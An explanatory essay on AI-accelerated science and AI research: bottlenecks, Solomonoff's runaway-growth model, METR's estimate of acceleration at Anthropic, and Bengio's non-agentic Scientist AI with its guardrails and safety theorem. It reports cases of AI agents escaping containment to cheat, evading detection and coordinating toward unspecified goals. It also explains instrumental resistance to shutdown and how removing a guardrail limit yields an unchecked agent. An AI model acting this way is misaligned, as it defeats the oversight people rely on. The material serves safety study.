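Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Suppose one idea in a million is right. A computer that checks each idea in a thousandth of a second can test a million in 17 minutes, while a laboratory that takes a week per test and runs 1,000 tests at a time needs 19 years.

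Uncertain results make the problem worse. Suppose that one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, and that an experiment confirms 80 percent of true hypotheses but also 5 percent of false ones. Of 1,000 hypotheses, about 51 will pass, each with only a 1.6 percent chance of being true. After two independent successes the chance is 20 percent, and after three it is 80 percent. An AI that proposes far more hypotheses of lower quality would need even more rounds of testing.

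*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will speed up fields at different rates, depending on how well each can remove such bottlenecks, with formal and theoretical fields likely to benefit first. In the short term, experienced laboratory scientists could help by rejecting unpromising experiments before anyone pays for them.

### Simulations and automated laboratories

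When scientists already know the rules of a system, a simulation can replace many experiments. A commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* raised DeepMind's AlphaZero as an objection. Starting with only the rules of chess, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing millions of games against itself, with no data from outside the computer. Chess is unusual because it can be simulated perfectly. A simulated cell contains only the biology that its programmers put in, so it can reveal unexpected consequences of that biology but not a mechanism they left out.

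Automated laboratories get their data from real materials, and they can run many experiments in parallel. In the example of the 1,024 genes, a robot could number the genes from 0 to 1,023 and write each number with ten binary digits. For each digit, it would run an experiment with all the genes that have a 1 in that position switched off. The ten results give the binary digits of the responsible gene's number. If each experiment takes a week, running all ten in parallel finds the gene in one week instead of ten.

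This works because the robot can plan all ten experiments in advance. In most research, each experiment depends on the result of the last, so they have to be done one after another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found only nine systems that closed the whole loop from hypothesis to revised hypothesis. In seven of them, a computer program or another mechanical test checked the results. Only one of the nine, a 2020 system called CAMEO that searched for new materials, had been externally validated by physical experiments. The robot scientist at Chalmers is a more recent attempt to close the loop in biology.

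*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes laboratories that would offer experiments as a service, which an AI could order as easily as it runs a program. It also suggests that AI could match patients to clinical trials faster. Both would shorten the wait between experiments, but they would not make cells grow or diseases develop faster. A trial that measures five-year survival would still take at least five years. Machine-learning research doesn't have these biological delays, although its largest experiments still need a lot of computing time.

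## Whether automated discovery would speed up AI development

AI research is a science, and most of its experiments run on computers. A general model-finding system could therefore study how neural networks learn and help to design its own successor. Suppose a network's avoidable prediction error, the part above the irreducible error, falls by 7 percent each time its developers double the computing power used to train it. A system could infer this rule from the logs of a few small training runs and predict, before the developers paid for a run a thousand times larger, that it would cut the avoidable error by about half.

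If an AI system helped build a successor that was better at research, that successor could help design the next system sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. A small speed-up that grows with each generation could bring very powerful AI years earlier than past trends suggest.

### Solomonoff's forecast of 1985

Ray Solomonoff, who developed the theory of universal induction, quantified this loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The paper begins with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as milestone A and describes six more milestones.

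| Milestone | Description | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
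| F | A capacity near that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
| G | A capacity many times greater | About 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means ten, milestone G falls between 2022 and 2076.

In his 1985 forecast of self-improving AI, Solomonoff saw the general theory of intelligence as the main bottleneck, because too few people were working on it. He saw promise in Douglas Lenat's programs for inventing concepts and rules of thumb, and in the research on scientific discovery by Gary Bradshaw, Pat Langley and Herbert Simon, who created Bacon. Neither group was trying to write a general theory, but he thought their methods would be easy to generalise.

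The milestones have not arrived in Solomonoff's order. Language models can read almost any English text and help to write the code for their successors, but their developers did not have a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff partly allowed for this, as he thought engineers might build something superficially like milestone E by running many specialised programs on a very fast computer.

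### His growth model

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including artificial researchers, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff's first equation is

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*.

Researchers arrive faster if spending rises or computing gets cheaper. If *R* is 1 and prices stay the same, one year's spending buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The second equation is

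d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

A larger community lowers the price of computing faster. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when *c* is 1, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would double it every two years.

The second equation can also be written as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Dividing it by the first gives d*x*/d*c* = *Ac*/*R*, so *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*). Substituting this into the first equation gives

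d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Growth proportional to *c*² reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas the community's growth would be exponential and never reach infinity if it were proportional to *c*. Exact integration gives slightly shorter times than Solomonoff's.

| *R* | Solomonoff's time to infinity (years) | Exact time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
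| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His own scenario used the middle row. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Matching the computer science community would take 10,000 such machines, which would have cost $100 billion then. If prices halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, the scenario would reach infinity in about 2036.

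Most of the growth happens at the end. With *R* at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold. By then a dollar would buy about 8,700 times as much computing power as at the start, and this figure would be doubling every two weeks. A modern chip takes months to manufacture, so the equations must fail before that point.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weakest part of his model was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past progress had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and his expectation that more would be discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely.

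In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a human-level machine by a factor of 3 to 10. But he thought he had overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

### When discoveries get harder

The model assumes that every doubling of *x* takes the same amount of research. In practice, researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. One way to include this is to divide the rate of progress by a power of *x*:

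d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*^β.

If β is 0, this is Solomonoff's equation. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, and if β is 2, it takes four times as much.

Dividing by the first equation as before gives *x*^β d*x* = (*A*/*R*)*c* d*c*. Once *c* is large, *x* is therefore proportional to *c*^(2/(1 + β)), and so is the rate at which the community grows. For β below 1, the exponent is above 1, and growth still becomes infinite in a finite time. At β = 1, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. For β above 1, the community grows only as a power of time. The next table again uses an *R* of 0.1.

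| β | Type of growth | Years until the community is 100 times larger | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runaway | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | Runaway | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 1 | Exponential | 36 | Never |
| 2 | Proportional to the cube of time | 81 | Never |

The history of computer chips suggests a low β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed about 15 percent more researchers than the last, which corresponds to a β of 0.2. If this also held for computing power per dollar, growth in the model would run away. But the model has no limit on factories, energy or experiments. According to i-SCOOP, Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* leaves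 open whether self-improvement would run away or level off as experiments, chip manufacturing or funding failed to keep pace.

### Automating science or automating everything

In a 2021 essay series, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, extended the argument from computing to technology in general. He asked what would happen if an AI system could do all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He called such a system PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement).

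His argument starts from economic history. For thousands of years, more people meant more ideas, and better ideas let the land support more people. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. But a company could copy a digital researcher as soon as it had the hardware, so more wealth would again mean more researchers and more ideas. Growth could then become explosive, as in Solomonoff's equations. PASTA would have to do more than find models, since scientists also choose questions, build equipment and persuade others to test their ideas.

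In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, objected that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They argued that research and development accounted for only a modest part of past economic growth, and that AI could raise output enormously just by adding workers. They also thought researchers' jobs involve so many kinds of tasks that an AI able to do all of them could do most other jobs too. If so, broad automation would be well under way before AI had fully replaced scientists.

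If AI did 80 percent of a researcher's work a hundred times faster and left the other 20 percent unchanged, the whole job would go only 4.8 times faster.

This objection is stronger against Karnofsky's claim about the whole economy than against the narrower claim that AI will speed up AI research. AI researchers mostly write code, run it and interpret the results, so they depend less on manual work than biologists or engineers do. A 4.8-fold speed-up would still be enough to change the pace of AI development, even if it had little immediate effect on the rest of the economy.

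### Research as training

In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, shash42 proposes that training a system to do research would itself make it generally capable, even if it never designs its successor. Pretraining on internet text gave language models much of humanity's existing knowledge, and training on discovery would teach them to acquire new knowledge.

The argument that automated discovery would speed up AI development rests on the skills research requires. A project can take months, so a system has to plan far ahead and revise the plan as results come in. Experiments are expensive, so it has to learn a lot from each one. It also has to reason about uncertainty and explore questions that nobody has asked. A system that developed these skills through science could use them elsewhere. Science also suits training because its literature is large and open,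 and checking a result is often much faster than finding it.

shash42 admits to having little idea of what the training process would look like. Scientific papers are poor lessons, because they usually reveal the main insight at the start and leave out the failed attempts. Feedback from experiments is also slow. In the week that one biology experiment takes, a system could receive 600,000 rewards from mathematics problems that a computer checks in a second each.

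No experiment has yet tested the full proposal, but it points to a weakness in the usual argument about model finding. A system that only fits formulas to tables of data would practise few of the skills used in research, so model finding could lead to general ability only if the system trained on the whole research loop.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that use language models as research assistants. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited whole files.

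METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

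The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

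Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic's newer models are less tuned to benchmarks than their competitors. The tasks in these benchmarks also have clear answers, and the latest models already solve many of them.

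Unreleased models make it much harder to explain AI progress as steady apart from a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos. The public models alone could fit that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The investigation is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but weaker evidence about how much of the speedup AI caused.

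### How much faster the researchers must work

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

1. *Software is only one source of progress.* A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half the growth, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
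2. *Labour is only one input to software research.* Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each, tripling that rate with labour alone takes nine times as much labour.
3. *Discoveries get harder.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

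Cotra allows for software progress that is two to three times faster, which means four to nine times as much labour. After the third step, she adjusts that multiple to about ten, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff informally report.

The first step depends on how much past progress came from software. If software supplied 80 percent of the growth, software would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total rate of progress, which would take about five times as much labour.

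The second step also makes the condition for runaway growth stricter. If the rate of progress depends on the square root of *c*, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, Solomonoff's equation gives runaway growth only when β is below 0.5, instead of below 1. The figure of 0.2 for computer chips would still meet this condition, but the figure for AI algorithms is much less certain.

Researchers' own reports are a poor guide to the speed-up. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. The amount of code written is also a poor measure. According to a July note from METR (2026), AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It may also help people write low-stakes code twenty times as fast, but if that code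 is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as their usual work, the result is worth between one and four times their usual output. METR guesses that a 3.5-fold speed-up of researchers would be enough to double overall progress, well below Cotra's figure.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported a different result in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, while about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

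By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and fix faults, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

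Both accounts could be accurate. The October report covered only Argon, the first of the four models. AI can also help with many tasks before the overall pace changes, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic may differ because they have different models, amounts of computing power and ways of working. A faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can turn one advance into several products. The October report drew on measurements, so it deserves more weight than an interview without figures.

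### Choosing which experiments to run

Computing power for experiments is scarce, so it matters a great deal which experiments are run. In Cotra's simple model, an AI that chose experiments well enough to learn as much from half the computing power would have the same effect as doubling the computing power. Tripling the rate of software progress would then take 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine times as much.

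shash42 found the language models of 2025 poor at this. When they discussed research, they proposed far too many experiments for testing a single hypothesis. That impression is anecdotal, and newer models may do better.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more systematic test of a related skill, judging a project before it starts. The researchers showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the paper estimates that human researchers agree on 77 percent.

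The score measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. It still suggests that in August 2026 models were worse than researchers at deciding which questions are worth pursuing.

### Forecasts and what would decide between them

According to Mowshowitz, METR's investigation led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He wrote in November 2026 that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, and that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra wrote that month that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both extrapolations are based on METR's estimate for a single company.

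Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the date for a "true automated AI researcher".

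The evidence also fits much later dates. METR's lowest figure for the acceleration was 1.1, and Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could slow progress.

The date also depends on what the AI is forecast to do. An AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it outperformed good lawyers, teachers and managers at everything they do, especially if progress depends on tasks that a computer can check. The main uncertainties are whether AI research will keep accelerating and whether the gains will spread to other work.

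The table lists some measurements that would help to settle both.

| Measurement | Result that would favour the early dates | Result that would favour the late dates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability on new, harder tasks | The rate keeps rising beyond twice the old one | The rate levels off or falls back |
| Research needed for each doubling of software efficiency | It rises slowly | It at least doubles each time |
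| Output of similar research teams with and without the newest models | About ten times as much with them | Two or three times as much with them |
| Quality of work that no computer can check | It improves along with benchmark scores | It improves much more slowly |

The first row matters because a single speed-up and a feedback loop can look the same for a year. A new tool that doubled everyone's pace once would leave progress at twice the old rate, while a feedback loop would keep raising the rate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines rapid acceleration as progress more than three times as fast, and even the top of the confidence interval for Anthropic's models is slightly below that. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Kinniment,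 Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Researchers could obtain the figures in the third row soonest. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that evidence could settle the question of the current speed-up now, and that the answer would change forecasts in either direction. The second row requires data that only the companies have. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted both.

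## Whether a system that only explains can be kept from pursuing goals

An AI system that speeds up research would be much safer if it had no goals of its own. A system with a goal, even a harmless one, is usually more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off and it controls more money and computers, so it may come to resist or deceive the people in charge. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, discussed recent cases in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). In these cases, AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

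Bengio wants to build a system that explains the world and does nothing else. If he succeeds, people could get many of the benefits of a general model-finding system without creating an agent. Critics of such plans reply that difficult research requires planning, and that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent afterwards.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories about the causes of the observed data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer each question with a probability.

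The world model weights theories much as Solomonoff did, by how well they fit the data and how short they are. The inference machine then averages their predictions. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally plausible, but one puts a patient's risk of liver damage at zero and the other at 40 percent. A system that relied on one theory might report no risk, but a Scientist AI would report 20 percent.

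Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a theory can be short even when its consequences are hard to work out. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. They therefore expect the world model to need only enough real data to identify the best theories. To train the inference machine, the world model could then generate as many artificial examples as computing power allows. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

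The design also separates what people say from what is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including lies and wishful thinking. A Scientist AI would record only that a person wrote a sentence, and would treat the sentence's truth as one possible reason they wrote it. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would give the claim a very low probability because it conflicts with most other data.

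### The proposed safeguards

According to the 2025 paper, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only report probabilities and would have no goals. A goal here means a preference for one outcome over another. A program that sorts photographs by their most probable label has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers arbitrarily give one label twice the weight of another.

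Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards to stop goals from developing by accident.

1. *A fixed training objective.* Training only adjusts the network to fit a fixed set of data and prior assumptions. What happens in the world after people read the answers has no effect on it.
2. *One correct answer.* The theories and data determine a single probability for each consistent question, so the system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects. A question with an impossible premise has no correct answer, and the system should reject it.
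3. *No memory between questions.* Each question goes to a fresh copy, which makes it harder for the system to pursue a long-term plan.
4. *Hypothetical questions.* Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.
5. *A guardrail.* A second copy estimates the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and blocks it above a set threshold.

A Scientist AI could still help to choose experiments. For each possible experiment, it would sample a theory and a likely result from its own probabilities, then calculate how much the result would reduce its uncertainty. In the earlier example, one of 1,024 genes causes a disease. Switching off half of them provides 1 bit of information, while switching off a single gene provides about 0.011 bits on average. The system can choose the more informative experiment without preferring any particular result, and people would carry it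 out.

### LawZero and its safety theorem

Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that philanthropic backers supplied $40 million. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale.

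LawZero published a formal safety argument in June. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents it as the case for an AI that would watch, judge and block the models companies already use. The argument is theoretical. For example, it sets requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts but does not supply a finished algorithm.

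The argument addresses the danger that training might accidentally produce a predictor that understates certain risks in a coordinated way, so that its guardrail lets a harmful plan through. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If a huge number of untrained networks were grouped by how far their predictions are from the correct probabilities, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained network is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

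They argue that C is small because training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers, and that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could gravely harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

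However, a neural network's errors are often related. If one network in a million had a single flaw that produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least one in a million. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but without that assumption there is no figure for R, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly.

Checking one answer at a time is also not enough. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1 percent, and the increases compounded, the odds would be about 21,000 times as high. LawZero therefore assumes that an ideal predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable, and leaves the designers of each particular system to show that it does. The argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

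### Ruthenis's readable world model

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes to remove the agent in a different way, by compressing a large and varied dataset into a world model in a language people can read, such as Python. Researchers would then study the model like a textbook or a large piece of software. Ruthenis hopes it would contain enough knowledge to make advanced AI safe or to enhance human intelligence.

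He gives several reasons for thinking this feasible.

- *People already do it.* Human working memory is tiny, yet people understand biology by learning about cells, then tissues, then organs. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has a structure that one can learn in simple steps.
- *Compression should reveal that structure.* Suppose 1,000 dogs in a database share 200 bits of description. Repeating the description takes 200,000 bits, while stating it once and referring to it by a 10-bit name takes 10,200. A good compressor would therefore discover the concept of a dog.
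- *The choice of language should keep the result readable.* A neural network written in Python is very long, because each parameter takes up space. If the best concepts are unfamiliar, the shortest way to define them should be a chain of simple definitions that a person can follow.
- *The search need not use readable steps.* Earlier symbolic systems failed, in his view, because they tried to learn by moving from one symbolic model to another. He requires only that the final product be symbolic.

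He also argues that readability adds only a fixed number of bits to the model, however much data it covers. But those bits could make the model much harder to find, because each one doubles the time a search like Levin's takes.

Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems.

| Subproblem | What the system must do | His assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Find the high-level object that many small parts make up, such as a cell from its molecules | Well-developed theory |
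| "Truesight" | Recognise a known object in unfamiliar data, such as the same person seen by different cameras | Clear idea, no formal version |
| Dataset-assembly | Divide raw data into sets that share one structure | Only preliminary ideas |

Learning abstractions requires many examples of the same thing, which are hard to recognise without already having abstractions. Dataset-assembly is supposed to solve this problem, but it is the part of the plan he knows least about, so his estimate of three to five years, or at most a decade, looks optimistic. A commenter who works on program synthesis doubted that the plan would get that far, and could not see what advantage it had over decades of existing work.

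Ruthenis admits that specific ideas for sufficiently powerful compression methods are "obviously dual-use". He plans to share them only with people he trusts, because someone else could use the same world model to build a more capable agent. When a commenter objected that companies had quickly turned language models into agents, he replied that groups do keep commercial secrets. Secrecy is a weak safeguard for a method that would be worth a great deal of money, and it would have to last for as long as the method remained dangerous.

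### Why research may require planning

Scientists spend much of their time deciding what to do next. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024) that hard research involves long projects with many unforeseen obstacles. To complete such projects reliably, a system has to notice when a plan has failed, find another way and keep working towards the same result. A system that does this is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters for safety, even if its developers don't describe it that way.

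Choosing the most informative experiment is only a small part of this work. Suppose a laboratory can run a routine experiment every month that provides 1 bit of information, or it can spend the first month building an instrument, which provides no information that month but raises the yield of each later experiment to 10 bits. Over a year, the routine experiments provide 12 bits, while building the instrument leads to 110. A system that compares only the information from the next step will never build the instrument. To choose it, the system has to compare whole sequences of actions and then treat building it as a subgoal.

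A commenter on Ruthenis's plan raised a similar objection, that only an agent that wants something can decide which facts are worth learning. The commenter pointed out that someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could learn endless facts about them, including whether a sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in its wool. Ruthenis replied that people could decide what is worth learning when they select the data, and could combine the model's concepts into inventions themselves.

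Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that leaving the decisions to people would be enough. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he argues that AI able to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people can would be dangerous partly because of the plans it could produce. He expects most of the possible plans that would achieve an extremely ambitious technical goal to be disastrous, because few would happen to protect people along the way. If so, a question-answering system with no goals could still write a plan that kills its users when they carry it out.

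Bengio and colleagues answer in the 2026 paper that ordinary software around the predictor, or people, can do the necessary planning. The software's goals would be written down, so auditors could inspect them. They also argued in 2025 that most research stays within one field, where a narrow system may be enough. AlphaFold, for instance, has been very useful to biologists without planning anything.

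This solution is harder than it sounds because there are too many plans to check one by one. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion plans. A program that used the predictor to check one plan every millisecond would need more than 300 years to check them all. It therefore needs a learned guide that suggests promising plans, and the easiest way to train one is to reward suggestions that succeed. That would bring back training on consequences, which the design was supposed to avoid. LawZero's rule is that any learned part that chooses which tools to use must be judged by whether it improves predictions, rather than by its effects in the world. Such a guide could suggest useful calculations, but it is less clear that it could learn to run a ten-year research project.

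### Adding a planner to a predictor

Even if research does not need an agent, a user can make one from a good predictor with a short program.

1. Write down a goal and list some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

AIXI has the same structure, in that it combines an ideal predictor with an exhaustive search. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident.

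*AI Safety* (2026) describes a version of this arrangement with a safety check. A separate agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the consequences. Before it allows the action, the surrounding system compares the estimates with limits that people have set. In the following illustration, the limit on serious harm is 1 percent.

| Action | Chance of fixing the fault | Chance of serious harm |
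|---|---|---|
| Install the patch everywhere now | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Test it on a few machines first | 70 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Do nothing | 10 percent | 0.5 percent |

The system would test the patch first. If a user deleted the limit, perhaps by changing one line of code, they would have an agent that installed the patch everywhere. The predictor's outputs would be equally truthful in both cases.

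*AI and World Models* (2026) also argues that if a Scientist AI is technically feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that designs things using a similar world model. The two would face many of the same difficulties. An Engineer AI could produce useful inventions, but solving the scientific half of the problem would make such an agent much easier to build. Companies already sell research agents, so many people would probably want to build it.

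### What the theorem about agents proves

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind ask whether, conversely, an agent needs a predictor. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its environment. They also show how to extract the model just by offering the agent goals and watching what it chooses.

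Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light 70 percent of the time. An experimenter tells the agent that it will press the button 100 times and asks it to choose a goal in advance: either the light comes on at most *k* times, or it comes on more than *k* times. A capable agent chooses "more than" if *k* is 50 and "at most" if *k* is 90. Its choice changes when *k* is close to 70, so the experimenter can infer the 70 percent probability from its behaviour.

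An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when *k* is near 70, because both goals are then about equally likely to succeed. Longer tasks narrow this uncertain range roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of presses. With 10,000 presses instead of 100, the probability estimate is about ten times more precise.

The theorem assumes an environment with a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that do not change. It also applies only to agents with general abilities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's agents could earn high rewards despite poor world models because each had to do only one narrow task. Richens and colleagues show that the conclusion does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

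The theorem shows that every general agent has a world model, but it doesn't imply that a world model must have goals, so Bengio's plan is consistent with it. The theorem also shows how much someone building an agent would gain from a system like his, since every general agent has to acquire an accurate world model anyway.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor without goals can still influence the world, because people react to its forecasts. For example, a bank's customers might stay calm if a trusted system puts the bank's chance of failure below 20 percent, and rush to withdraw their money otherwise. Suppose the bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if they stay calm and a 99 percent chance if they rush.

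| Published chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Does the forecast come true? | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | Yes | 0.29 bits |
| 50 percent | 99 percent | No | 1 bit |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | Yes | 0.08 bits |

Forecasts of a 5 percent and a 99 percent chance that the bank will fail are both correct once people have read them. The 99 percent forecast has the lower expected error, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If developers rewarded the system for how accurate its forecasts were after publication, it could learn to forecast 99 percent and so ruin the bank, although nobody had given it any goal except accuracy.

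Bengio and colleagues propose two answers to this problem. The 2025 paper recommends asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which gives 5 percent. In the 2026 paper, the surrounding software finds all the self-fulfilling forecasts and chooses one by a published rule, such as the lowest chance of harm. That rule also gives 5 percent, but it gives the software an explicit preference, and someone has to decide what counts as harm.

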